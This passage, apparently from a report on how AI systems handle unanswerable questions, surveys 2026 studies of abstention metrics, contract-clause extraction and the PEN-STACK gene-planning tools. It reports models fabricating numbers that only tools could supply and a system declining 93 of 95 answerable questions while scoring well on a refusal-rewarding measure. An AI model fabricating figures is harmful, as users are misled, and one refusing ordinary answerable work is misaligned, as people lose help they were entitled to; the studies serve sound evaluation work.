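Software that always returns its best match does badly when the source contains no answer. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026) tested a system that extracts clauses from contracts. The system returned at least one candidate for 45.4% of the 2,938 questions where the contract contained no such clause. In six categories, it returned a candidate every time the clause was absent. One cause was a fallback setting with a very low threshold, which an operator could change.

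*MuninAI* (2026) describes a good way to test whether a system declines when it should. The researchers ask 50 questions about papers in their collection, then ask them again after removing the 49 source papers. The system should answer the first time and decline the second. Before each run, they confirm that the papers are in the first collection and missing from the second, because a leftover copy would make a correct answer look like an error. The mileage service could run the same test by hiding the travel policy. If the assistant still answers 0.62, it must have got the figure from somewhere other than the policy.

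### Scores that reward refusal

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) uses two measures for abstention:

abstention precision = appropriate abstentions / all abstentions

abstention recall = appropriate abstentions / (appropriate abstentions + wrong answers)

A system that declines every question gives no wrong answers, and its recall is perfect because it declines every unanswerable question. But its precision, the share of declined questions that are unanswerable, is low unless most of the questions are unanswerable.

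*Meet, Compare, or Abstain* (2026) tested its system on 130 questions, 35 of which had no answer in the available text. The system correctly declined 34 of those 35 and scored 0.94 on what the paper calls a precision measure. But it also declined 93 of the 95 questions that did have an answer, and answered only one of them correctly. The paper's measure uses only the 35 unanswerable questions, so a system that declined everything would score 1.00. By the definition above, the system's abstention precision is 34/127, or 27%, the same as for declining all 130. The paper reports the low rate of correct answers separately, and readers need both numbers.

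The opposite fault is more common. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examines four of the best-known tests of language models and finds that none gives credit for declining to answer. This creates the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues described.

Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson encountered a different form of needless refusal. Their *PEN-STACK* (2026) is a set of tools for planning gene insertions in the human genome. Each number in a plan must come from one of the tools, and the system returns "unknown" if no tool can supply it. They gave each of three models 40 planning goals. Each goal required six numbers that only a tool could calculate, for a total of 240 per model.

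| Model | Made up without tools | Made up after a warning | Made up with tools | Handled through a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| Nemotron, 120 billion parameters | 100% | 0% | 0% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 97.1% | 2.1% | 0% | 27% |

The last column includes cases where the tool returned "unknown". With the tools, the three models do equally well if judged only by how many numbers they made up. But the smallest model left most of the work undone, and a model that never wrote a number would also get a perfect score. The researchers conclude that grounding reduced fabrication but did not make the models more capable.

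The researchers also asked 30 questions that the models should have declined to answer. Without tools or a warning, the models again made up 90% to 100% of the numbers. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the prompt for the plans told the models to fill in all six fields. The warning alone worked almost as well as the tools, though the researchers note that zero errors in 240 is still compatible with a true error rate of up to 1.58%.

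*Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends reporting three numbers together for agents that take actions: how often the agent stops when it should, how often it refuses harmless work, and how many of its refusals name the specific thing that was missing. For the mileage assistant, "I can't answer that" and "I couldn't find the travel policy in force on 3 March" would count equally in the first two numbers, but only the latter reply lets the employee know to ask the finance department for the policy.
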